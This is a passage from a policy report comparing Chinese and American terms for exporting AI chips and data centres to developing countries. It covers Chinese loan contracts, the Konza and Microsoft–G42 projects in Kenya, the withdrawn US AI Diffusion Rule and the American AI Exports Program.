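Training is a smaller part of the offer. In 2024 Beijing promised ten AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and Huawei runs courses in many of its markets. Rose argues that engineers trained on Chinese tools, together with maintenance contracts and shared data standards, make it expensive to change supplier later. That is plausible, but Rose also says the choice of vendor becomes nearly impossible to reverse with American systems, and treats this as an advantage of those systems.

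China presents these offers as a public good. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for more computing infrastructure in developing countries, shared AI resources and cross-border work on open-source software. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping repeated the call for openness in 2026. The plan is not binding and sets no specific conditions for countries that buy Chinese equipment, but it gives partner governments a respectable reason to buy it.

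### What the loan contracts require

The buyer takes on more obligations when China lends the money as well as selling the equipment. *How China Lends* examined 100 loan contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. All of those signed since 2014 had a confidentiality clause, and some of these clauses covered even the existence of the debt. About 30 per cent of the contracts required the borrower to keep money in a special account, which the lender could use as security. Nearly three-quarters barred the borrower from including the loan in a joint restructuring with other creditors.

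All the contracts from the China Development Bank, one of the two main state lenders, treated the end of diplomatic relations with China as a default. A borrower that recognised Taiwan might therefore have to repay everything at once. The common statement that Chinese finance comes without political conditions needs qualifying, although borrowers do not have to open their budgets or reform their courts.

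The contractor is usually chosen before the loan is made, so the borrower cannot use the credit to hire a cheaper one. Two Chinese loans for a fibre-optic network in Kenya, made in 2012 and 2016, each paid the full cost of a contract that Huawei had signed with the government about two years earlier. According to AidData, a research group that tracks these loans, the Export-Import Bank of China, a Kenyan bank and several government bodies signed an escrow agreement for them in 2017. An escrow account holds money under agreed rules about who may draw on it.

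Confidentiality and poor record-keeping can leave even the borrower unsure what it owes. When Kenya's Auditor-General reviewed the fibre network, the available loan papers covered only $91.3 million of a $175 million tender, according to the China-Global South Project's *Kenyan Government Finds Irregularities in Chinese ICT Loan Audit*. The agreements for the first phase were missing.

These are commercial conditions in this report's terms, except for the clause on diplomatic relations. They protect the lender's money and the contractor's sale, but do not require anyone to secure chips, limit surveillance or test AI models. The claim that Chinese offers carry fewer conditions is therefore roughly right about governance as Washington understands it, but misleading about the total burden on the buyer. A finance minister might prefer seven years of customer checks to two decades of debt to a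 single lender.

### Two data centres in Kenya

Kenya has tried both kinds of deal. Huawei built a government data centre with Chinese credit at Konza, a planned technology city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre in Kenya in May 2024.

| | Konza | Microsoft and G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Contract in June 2017, loan in April 2019 | Announced in May 2024 |
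| Cost | About $170 million | $1 billion |
| Finance | Chinese state loan to Kenya at 2 per cent | Company investment, with payments guaranteed by Kenya |
| Main demand on Kenya | Use Huawei and repay the loan by 2038 | Pay for a set amount of capacity every year |
| Planned completion | June 2022 | May 2026 |
| Present state | Data centre running at a loss, some other parts unfinished in mid-2025 | Stalled |

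Kenya's ICT ministry and Huawei conceived the Konza project together. The Export-Import Bank of China then lent 1.225 billion yuan for it, repayable over 19.5 years with no principal due for the first seven, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*. The loan was cheap compared with the dollar bonds Kenya sold a month after signing, at 7 and 8 per cent. But Kenya could spend it only on the Huawei contract, and the lender paid Huawei directly. The Auditor-General later questioned 4.4 billion shillings of these payments because the lender could not produce supporting documents, as Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment* reported.

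China's reputation for speed is only partly deserved. Huawei finished the first phase of the data centre in July 2020, three years after signing. The whole package was due in June 2022, but by then the bank had paid out only about half the loan. Three years later, the project was 92 per cent complete, according to the authority's own figures in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Konza Technopolis Development Authority* (2026).

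The data centre works, but few customers pay for it. In the year to June 2025 it earned 126.8 million shillings, about $1 million, and cost 188.1 million to administer. Interest on the full loan would be 24.5 million yuan a year, more than three times the data centre's revenue, although the loan also paid for street cameras, network upgrades and 23,000 virtual desktops. The auditor had complained the year before that the virtual desktop system was not being used, and this was still unresolved. A supplier that both designs the project and sells the equipment has little reason to keep the order small.

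Microsoft and G42 planned a much larger data centre in Kenya, powered by geothermal energy at Olkaria in the Rift Valley. It was to start at 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that around the start of May 2026 President William Ruto blamed the project's delay on the electricity supply, saying Kenya would have to cut off half the country to run the data centre.

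Electricity supply explains the trouble with the full project better than it explains the failure to start. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the government's investment agency, said Kenya generates about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at peak, so on paper it had room for the first 100. Okoth called the division of financial risk the main obstacle. In allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), Okoth said G42 wanted state guarantees for the expansion, which would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave a similar account. They said the companies asked Kenya to pay for a certain amount of capacity each year, and talks broke down when it could not promise enough.

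Kenyan taxpayers also carry the risk of an empty data centre at Konza, because they owe the Chinese bank the same amount whether or not anyone uses the servers. But that debt was much smaller than the guarantee to Microsoft and G42, which would have committed the current government to large payments as soon as their site opened. Chinese credit also made the cost easier to accept at the time, because the first repayment was not due until March 2026, almost seven years after President Uhuru Kenyatta's government signed for the loan.

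None of the reasons Kenyan officials have given for the delay involves export licences, security rules or a demand to remove Huawei equipment. This counts against the idea that American-backed projects lose out mainly because of their safeguards. In the bargaining model, the American deal had a low value to Kenya (U), so there was little to gain by loosening the safeguards (s).

The project may still survive in a smaller form. John Tanui, the senior official at Kenya's information ministry, told Bloomberg that talks had not ended, according to Quartz (2026). But in September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described it as Microsoft's most stalled African project. Tanui has also worked on the Chinese side of this competition, first as a Huawei executive in East Africa and then as head of the Konza authority.

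Chinese finance did not keep American companies out of Konza either. *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the authority signed an agreement with Amazon Web Services in August 2026. The agreement includes an "outpost", which is Amazon equipment installed on the customer's site. The Huawei deal evidently did not stop Kenya from bringing in a rival, whereas an American exclusion condition might have.

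The Konza data centre shows how Chinese companies finance and deliver such a project, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could fill one with advanced AI chips. Huawei signed the contract before it launched its Ascend AI chips, and the site mainly provides ordinary cloud services to government.

### Respect for sovereignty, and the surveillance objection

China presents its lack of conditions on use as a matter of principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others from developing AI. On this view, Kenya's parliament and courts should decide how Kenya uses its servers, and a foreign supplier that attaches rules about surveillance or military use is taking over part of their job. The argument appeals to governments that remember World Bank reform programmes.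 It also has some merit, since the United States writes its export conditions to protect American security and can change them without asking the buyer.

Selling a system without limits on its use respects the sovereignty of the government that signs, but the residents being watched may have had no say. The Konza package included a "public safe city" system, which Data Center Dynamics described as surveillance. Cameras can help police catch thieves and manage traffic, but also follow protesters. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped security officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the contract sets no limits on use, the supplier has no contractual grounds to stop such spying. A lender that asks for secrecy also makes it harder for journalists and members of parliament to find out what the state has bought.

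American terms would not necessarily protect those residents any better, since most of the conditions BIS attaches to AI chips concern who gets access to the chips. Kenyans worried about surveillance would have to rely mainly on their country's Data Protection Act, whichever company supplied the servers.

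## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration published a single set of terms for AI chips that covered every country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. No government has made a more comprehensive attempt to set uniform conditions on AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the compliance deadline, after months of complaints that strict terms would drive buyers to China, so that prediction was never tested.

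BIS justified the rule by saying that advanced AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expected large economic benefits if trusted operators ran such models in secure data centres. The rule was therefore meant to spread American chips as well as restrict them. Buyers who accepted stricter security would get more chips.

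### Three groups of countries

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based in these countries could receive any quantity of chips for use within the group without a licence, once they had signed a certificate. The least favoured group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licences for exports to these places, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, wherever those companies operated.

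The remaining countries, well over 100, formed a middle group that included Poland, Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Egypt and Kenya. For each of them, BIS could license chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million from the start of 2025 through 2027. It would normally approve applications until a country reached that limit, and refuse them after that. A government could get its limit raised, at most to double, by giving Washington formal assurances.

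The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, put the limit at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The limit counted computing power, so the number of chips allowed would have depended on the model. The estimate is about right for Nvidia's H200, which has a computing-power score of around 15,800, but the limit would have allowed only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The 21,500 A100-equivalents that Microsoft had built up in the UAE came to about a seventh of the limit.

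Small buyers were exempt from both the licence requirement and the limit. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance*, one buyer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H200s. The buyer had to certify that it was within its allowance and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user, and BIS counted all the subsidiaries of one parent company as a single buyer. The allowance was enough for a university or a hospital group, but a smuggler could obtain several allowances by using front companies with no common parent.

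### Validated end users

A validated end user is an operator that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS had long run such a programme for selected buyers in China and India. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), released at the end of September, extended it to data centres elsewhere. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote in *Export License Exception Expanded* that the attraction was that once an operator had met strict requirements, American exporters could ship to it under one general authorisation.

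A committee of officials judged each application. BIS's *Part 748* lists what the committee considered, such as the operator's record of following export rules, its ability to prevent diversion, its willingness to admit American inspectors and the quality of the host country's own export controls. The committee weighed these factors case by case, so an applicant could not know in advance what would be enough. The January 2025 rule added a fixed list of standards, published the amounts of computing power that approval would allow, and split the programme into two routes.

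Universal status was for companies such as Microsoft or Amazon that had their headquarters in the most favoured group of countries. One approval covered data centres in every country except Macau and those under an arms embargo. BIS undertook to decide complete applications within 30 days and to add no requirements beyond the published list. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the favoured group, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The company had to notify BIS of a new location 180 days before the first chips went there, so the process could take much longer than the 30 days allowed for a decision.

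Each grant of national status covered one country, and companies from the middle group could apply. BIS had no deadline for deciding on applications and could add requirements to suit the location. The operator's government also needed an arrangement with the US government, and the operator could lose its status if either side ended it. An American cloud company might therefore have been approved within a month while its Malaysian competitor waited for the two governments to reach an arrangement.

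### What a middle-group country could buy

Under the rule, a Polish cloud company that wanted 60,000 H200s by the end of 2025 could have bought only 1,700 a year without a licence. Even with licences, it could not have bought all 60,000, because the limit for the whole country was about 50,000. If the Polish government had given assurances and BIS had doubled the limit, the order would have been within it, but would have used three-fifths of Poland's three-year allowance.

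With national status, the company could have installed about 100,000 H200s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. These chips would not have counted against Poland's limit, so they would not have reduced the number other Polish buyers could import.

| Route | Limit on total processing performance | Approximate number of H200s | Limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year | Each buyer |
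| Ordinary licences, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | The whole country |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | The whole country |
| National status, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Each approved company |
| National status, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | Each approved company |

A single approved operator could therefore have installed more than six times what ordinary licences allowed an entire country. Critics who described the rule as a cap of 50,000 chips per country left this out. Their criticism would still have had some merit if approval had been slow or political, but nobody knows whether it would have been, because no one went through the process under the new rule.

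### What an approved operator had to do

Both routes used the same standards, which BIS set out in 19 numbered paragraphs. Where the following list mentions China, the standards also covered Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. An approved operator had to:

- run its data centres at FedRAMP High, the strictest level the US government sets for cloud services that handle its unclassified data, and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year;
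- build server rooms without windows, and have either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response;
- detect tampering with hardware and software, prepare for attempts to seize chips, and track chips from shipment to disposal;
- vet everyone with access, exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services, and look harder at those who had worked for Chinese companies;
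- keep usage logs and five years of compliance records, count its chips twice a year, and open its records and buildings to BIS auditors;
- store the weights of the most powerful closed models on dedicated machines, and limit how fast data could leave them so that an intruder could not copy the weights out;
- show that it did not depend on advanced chips or network equipment from Chinese companies, and report Chinese investors, lenders and joint ventures;
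- have no ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that US export rules restrict;
- ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other abuses of human rights.

BIS postponed the duties on site security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting until January 2026, to give operators time to prepare.

Most of these are security conditions. The ban on depending on Chinese equipment is an exclusion condition, and would have been awkward for the many operators in the Gulf and Southeast Asia whose networks run on Huawei. The human rights clause is a use condition, and it went much further than the export licences and company promises described above. A company with universal status would have risked losing that status everywhere if it rented computing power to a government that used it to track dissidents. The clause was still weak, because it relied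 on operators to investigate their own customers, and most would have been reluctant to accuse a government that paid them.

None of the standards required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, although BIS had cited such capabilities as a reason for the rule. The rule instead restricted who could hold the most powerful models. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations required a licence, which BIS would refuse by default if the recipient was based outside the favoured group. The licence requirement also covered weights that a foreign developer produced on American chips. Companies from the favoured group could store such weights in a middle-group country if the data centre met the main security standards, and customers there could use the models over the internet. However, approved operators needed BIS's permission to train such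 a model there.

The control on model weights did not apply to open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than would be needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. BIS had little reason to restrict the export of weights when anyone could download an equally capable model. A strong open release from DeepSeek or Alibaba could therefore have raised the threshold and freed some American closed models from the control.

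### The argument against the rule

The case against the rule, as its opponents made it in early 2025, has four steps:

1. Buyers resent limits that rank them below America's closest allies.
2. China can supply them instead.
3. Customers who switch to a Chinese supplier do not come back.
4. Strict conditions therefore cost the United States influence as well as sales.

There is good evidence that the rule caused resentment. On the day BIS released it, the European Commission objected that it treated some EU members worse than others, since Poland, Portugal and Greece were among the members in the middle group. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* also records complaints from allies and the American AI industry. But this resentment does not show that buyers would switch to Chinese suppliers. Poland, for example, could be angry with Washington and still never consider using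 Huawei chips in a government data centre.

The claim about Chinese supply came mainly from companies with a commercial interest in opposing the rule. Nvidia, which earns most of its revenue from data centre chips, would have lost sales under any limit on quantity, whether or not a Chinese competitor gained them. In January 2025 it called the rule misguided and warned that it would weaken American competitiveness. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* described the company's fear that Chinese platforms would fill the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the withdrawal that May and said the rule's basic assumptions had been wrong.

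Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the most complete version of the argument in February 2025. He named Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel among the friendly countries in the middle group, and predicted that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to China, much as many had turned to Huawei for 5G. Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the limits on quantity but keep the security standards, which it had expected in January to meet. This suited Microsoft because it already ran data centres at FedRAMP High for the US government, while a smaller foreign competitor might have needed years to reach that level. The ceiling of 7 per cent per country, by contrast, limited Microsoft's own expansion.

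Even the argument's best-known advocate gave little reason to drop the requirements for guards, audits and staff checks. Buyers and suppliers mostly objected to how the rule ranked countries and how many chips it allowed.

Those who doubted that China could fill the gap pointed to Huawei's output. Kessler's maximum for that output in 2025 equals, in number of chips, the combined ordinary limits of four middle-group countries, and Chinese customers would take some of those chips. Sacks's worry about where Huawei would be in five years is a fair reason to review the limits regularly, but a weaker reason to abandon them in 2025, because the rule's limits for ordinary licences ran only to 2027 and BIS had planned yearly reviews after that.

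The claim that lost customers would not return assumes that switching suppliers is hard. Smith told a Senate committee in May 2025 that whichever country's technology spread first would be hard to displace. This is plausible, but it also favours Nvidia, whose tools most of the world's AI engineers had learned to use by 2025. If switching is as hard as Smith said, few of Nvidia's existing customers would have left over a licensing rule, and the risk was mainly that it would lose countries buying their first large AI data centre. Chips also wear out or become outdated within several years, which gives a former supplier another chance to win the customer back. Phone networks last longer, so the comparison with 5G probably exaggerates the risk.

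### Diversion and leverage

Supporters of the rule also thought its opponents ignored the risks of loose terms. In April 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, urged the administration to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. It wanted a smaller exemption for small orders, because smugglers could exploit the exemption, and more money for enforcement. But it also wanted middle-group countries with good security to be allowed more chips. As evidence of smuggling, it cited cases in which people had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as tall tales. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese AI developers and gains if they have fewer chips.

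Better evidence came from a 2025 Center for a New American Security study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that there was little monitoring.

Sacks answered that modern AI servers are racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so an inspector can count them. Counting guards against theft if someone does it, and the rule would have required approved operators to do it twice a year. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting the servers from abroad.

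The remaining dispute was about how to define influence. Sacks and Smith measured it by market share, reasoning that a country that runs on American technology will tend to stay close to the United States. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, saw the rule as a way to use the American lead while it lasted, by making security standards a condition of access. He also recognised that this could backfire if the terms became too burdensome or the alternatives too good. The two views are partly compatible, because Washington cannot set terms for buyers who have switched to other suppliers, and a large market share gives it no say over surveillance or diversion unless it sets conditions. The limits on quantity and the security standards had very different advantages and drawbacks, and officials could have dropped one and kept the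 other.

### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS (2025), in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, announced that it was rescinding the rule, would later publish a regulation formalizing the rescission, and would issue a replacement. Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The rule remained in the regulations after the announcement, so Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the Commerce Department as having "initiated" a rescission.

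The worldwide licence requirement, the country limits, the control on model weights and both routes for approved operators therefore remained in the regulations, though BIS did not enforce most of them. In late August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still carried the full security standards in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. The rule had also written some older BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether those parts still applied, so exporters could not be sure which rules they had to follow. Older licence requirements remained in force for the Gulf states, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia still had to negotiate for chips, while Poland and Malaysia did not.

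BIS withdrew the rule on the grounds that it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The formal announcement did not mention Chinese competition for those countries' business. Officials such as Sacks made that argument elsewhere, and it may well have mattered most.

### The warning about Ascend chips

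The same day, BIS tried to make the Chinese offer less attractive. It first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls (Bloomberg Law, *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules*, 2025). BIS soon replaced this text (law firm Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The later version refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese AI chips, including Ascend.

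The legal document behind the announcement, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to the guidance, the foreign direct product rule probably covers these chips, as it does most others, so sending the designs to the factory, or the finished chips back to Huawei, would have required a BIS licence. Unless Huawei or its manufacturer had one, making the chips probably broke the law. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item when they know that such a violation has occurred, and the guidance gave public notice that one probably had.

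The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounted to a ban and applied to foreigners as well as Americans. BIS exempted only the testing of a chip to find out what it can do. Penalties include fines, prison and the loss of the right to receive American exports.

The United States would find it hard to imprison a foreign official for running a server. Losing access to American exports is a more realistic threat, and it works best against buyers who also need Nvidia chips or American software. A country that had already decided to rely entirely on Huawei would have less to lose. Within about a week of the American measure, China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking Chinese law.

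In the bargaining model, the withdrawal relaxed the American terms, while the warning lowered C, the value of the Chinese offer. These moves fit together poorly, because a lower C lets the US demand stricter terms. With the numbers used earlier, reducing C from 70 to 40 raises the strictest terms a buyer will accept from 3 to 6. If officials expected the warning to work, they could have insisted on audits and identity checks. If they expected buyers to ignore it, it gave them little protection against the competition they feared. Officials may simply have wanted to sell as many American chips as possible and cared less about how strict the terms were, which would explain both moves.

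BIS did add some duties that day. It published advice on spotting diversion and warned about letting Chinese companies train or run AI models on American chips. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, Morrison Foerster observed that companies had to check their customers more even as more countries opened up to them. But each company had to interpret these duties itself, and there was no required audit or published standard for the data centre.

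### What came afterwards

By December 2026 BIS had not issued a replacement of the same scope. It had acted piecemeal, easing the review of H200 sales to China in January 2026 and the treatment of the UAE in July. The interim rule of November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the control on model weights, and replaced it with narrower controls. Morrison Foerster notes that the interim rule kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule and an exception for companies that manufacture chips and servers.

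The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule also gave partner countries more to bargain over. The rule had offered Kenya and the UAE the same published limits, and any government could look up how many more chips its companies would get for accepting stricter security requirements. BIS could have refused requests for exceptions by arguing that a concession to one country would bring demands from a hundred others. Once Washington negotiated country by country, the terms depended much more on what each buyer could offer or threaten, which favoured governments with money to invest in the United States.

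## The American AI Exports Program

The AI Diffusion Rule set terms for countries that wanted American chips. The American AI Exports Program is meant to win those countries as customers before they choose a Chinese supplier. The US government picks groups of American companies, puts their products on a "menu", and has its diplomats offer them abroad. Each group must offer a full-stack package of chips, data centres or cloud services, AI models, security and applications, so a government can buy a whole working system from one group, much as Kenya did from Huawei at Konza.

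### From an executive order to 33 consortia

President Trump ordered the programme on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320. One of its aims is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" (quoted in the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025 by asking industry how it should work. From 1 April to 30 June 2026, it took applications from consortia, which are teams of companies that make a joint offer. A Commerce official told the news agency IANS that it received 78, three times as many as expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

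Commerce announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the security firm Palo Alto Networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). By then the department was calling the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". The department was due to open a second route on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form around one deal and supply only what it needs.

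Consortia on the menu receive government help but no contract. As of early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, no consortium appears to have announced a sale through the programme.

Big chip deals still seem to be made outside the exports programme. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out an agreement to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets security conditions on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, which BIS is to monitor. The announcement mentions Qatar's promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, but it does not mention the exports programme or any designated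 package.

Not every package in the program is an alternative to a Huawei data centre. Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes its package as running on the company's existing cloud and consisting largely of its own data tools, models and AI agents. That could be useful to a tax office, but it would not give a country its own computing power.

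### What a package must contain and who may sell it

The rules for the first round are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). This agency promotes American exports and belongs to the same department as BIS, which restricts them. A "pre-set" consortium has a standing offer and needs no buyer when it applies. It must cover five layers:

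1. hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming, finance or defence.

The consortium must be able to supply all five, though a buyer may take only some. Because cloud services count as infrastructure, a small country could rent computing power without building anything.

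One company, the "anchor member", leads the application. It must have its headquarters in the United States, no foreign parent and experience of selling abroad. The largest supplier by value in each layer must also belong to the consortium, so that an American firm cannot lead an offer without disclosing its main suppliers.

Foreign companies can join too. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI models, as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. For example, a French developer could use this exception to supply the models in a package for France, but not in one for Egypt.

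### The conditions in the call

The call regulates the sellers, so its requirements reach the buyer mostly through what the package contains.

| Kind of condition | Requirement | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Describe the privacy and security measures and the American or comparable standards they follow | Required, with no minimum level |
| Security | Identify export-control issues and describe the consortium's compliance programme | Required, but the end user can be unknown |
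| Exclusion | No members, subcontractors or local partners from a "country of concern" | No exceptions |
| Exclusion | No AI models owned or developed by companies from those countries, including open-weight models | No exceptions |
| Exclusion | Disclose any hardware or infrastructure from such companies | Disclosure only |
| Commercial | An American anchor member, and the largest supplier in each layer as a member | Required |
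| Commercial | At least 51 per cent US content in the hardware, by value | Commerce can accept less |
| Commercial | Models at least 51 per cent American-owned, or open-weight models that an American-owned company deploys and supports | Exception for national champions |
| Use | None | End use is one factor in the review |
| Safety | None | Not among the listed factors |

Applicants must also describe their target markets, foreign competitors, business model and the federal help they want, but reviewers use these items only for information.

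The strictest conditions exclude countries of concern, namely China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, has its main place of business there, or is majority-owned by Chinese owners. Simpson Thacher calls the exclusion of Chinese companies and technology "near total". The exception is that a consortium may include Chinese hardware if it discloses it. Since Chinese firms cannot be subcontractors, this probably allows ordinary parts such as cables and power equipment, which would be expensive to replace throughout a data centre.

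The ban on Chinese open-weight models probably matters more to buyers. A consortium could not include a DeepSeek model in its package, even if an American company had adapted and secured it. But the call does not stop a buyer from installing one later, or require a country to remove Huawei equipment it already has. The ban on local partners with Chinese majority owners could cause more trouble. If a country's only capable network company has such an owner, the consortium has to find someone else to install and maintain the system.

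Commerce presumes that a package meets the American-content test if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs and related services. For a package with $1 billion of hardware, that is $510 million. This could be hard to reach when the leading chips come from factories in Taiwan, so Commerce does not automatically reject a package that falls short.

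The programme sets no conditions of its own on how buyers use the systems. A consortium must obey existing export law, which restricts some military uses, but it does not have to promise that a buyer will not use the system to track dissidents. The call has no human rights clause like the one in the Diffusion Rule.

The program has no safety condition either. Its security layer is about protecting models and systems. Commerce did not ask for tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, though a consortium may run them anyway.

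The programme's security conditions are thin compared with the Diffusion Rule's guards, audits and staff checks. It leaves most of the detail to the export licence, which exporters still need wherever BIS requires one. That is reasonable for a standing offer, since nobody can vet a buyer who hasn't been named, but it means the government can list a package before anyone has checked who will use it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's website for the programme, *AI Consortia*, describes the buyers as "trusted", but the call sets no test of trustworthiness.

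### How Commerce chooses

Applications that meet the basic requirements go to a "national interest" review. The Secretary of Commerce decides after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The reviewers consider whether a proposal complies with the programme's rules and serves the aims of the executive order, and they assess its national security risks and cybersecurity. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners.

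The International Trade Administration wrote rivalry with China into the rules for this review. Each applicant must identify its foreign competitors, and its case is generally stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Egypt's 2026 tender for government data centres, which drew an American counter-offer, is an example of such a contest.

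The review was slower than planned. Commerce had intended to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that. Even the last applicants could have expected an answer by about 20 September, but they waited eight weeks longer. The large number of applications reasonably explains the delay, but the programme promises foreign governments speed and needs enough officials to deliver it. IANS reported that officials at Commerce and State were already warning in July that they had too few staff for the work.

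### What a designated consortium receives

Commerce offers three main kinds of help. American officials introduce the consortium to foreign governments and may lobby for it, BIS gives priority to its licence applications, and its requests for federal loans, guarantees or insurance go through a priority channel. A package receives one or more of these when officials judge that it serves American interests, but Commerce does not promise any of them.

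In the bargaining model, faster licences reduce the loss from delay and cheaper finance makes the American deal more valuable. Both raise the ceiling, meaning the strictest terms a buyer will accept. The ceiling was 1 in the earlier example, which had a strong Chinese offer and a four-month licence review. Halving the review to two months would raise it to 2, and credit worth 10 points to the buyer would raise it to 3. Washington could use the higher ceiling to ask for better audits or limits on surveillance, but in the call it asked for American content and no Chinese suppliers.

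Priority may not speed up licensing much, though. With 33 consortia, some led by the largest exporters, the priority queue could itself become slow. If BIS has no more staff than before, giving some applications priority will make exporters outside the programme wait longer. Simpson Thacher noted reports of large licensing backlogs and staff departures at Commerce, which made priority attractive to applicants but harder to deliver.

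The call does not allow BIS to skip a check or drop a licence condition for a designated package. An official under pressure to close a deal might review it less carefully, but there is no public evidence yet on whether this happens.

The programme's offer of finance is also weaker than it sounds. A consortium can ask for direct loans, equity investments, political risk insurance and several other forms of support, but the programme only refers these requests to lenders, which each apply their own standards. An American referral is not comparable to the cheap Chinese loan for Konza until a lender approves the credit.

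Such help could have mattered to the stalled Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya. A US loan guarantee might have let the companies ask Kenya for a smaller payment commitment. It would also have moved some of the risk to American taxpayers.

### Pax Silica

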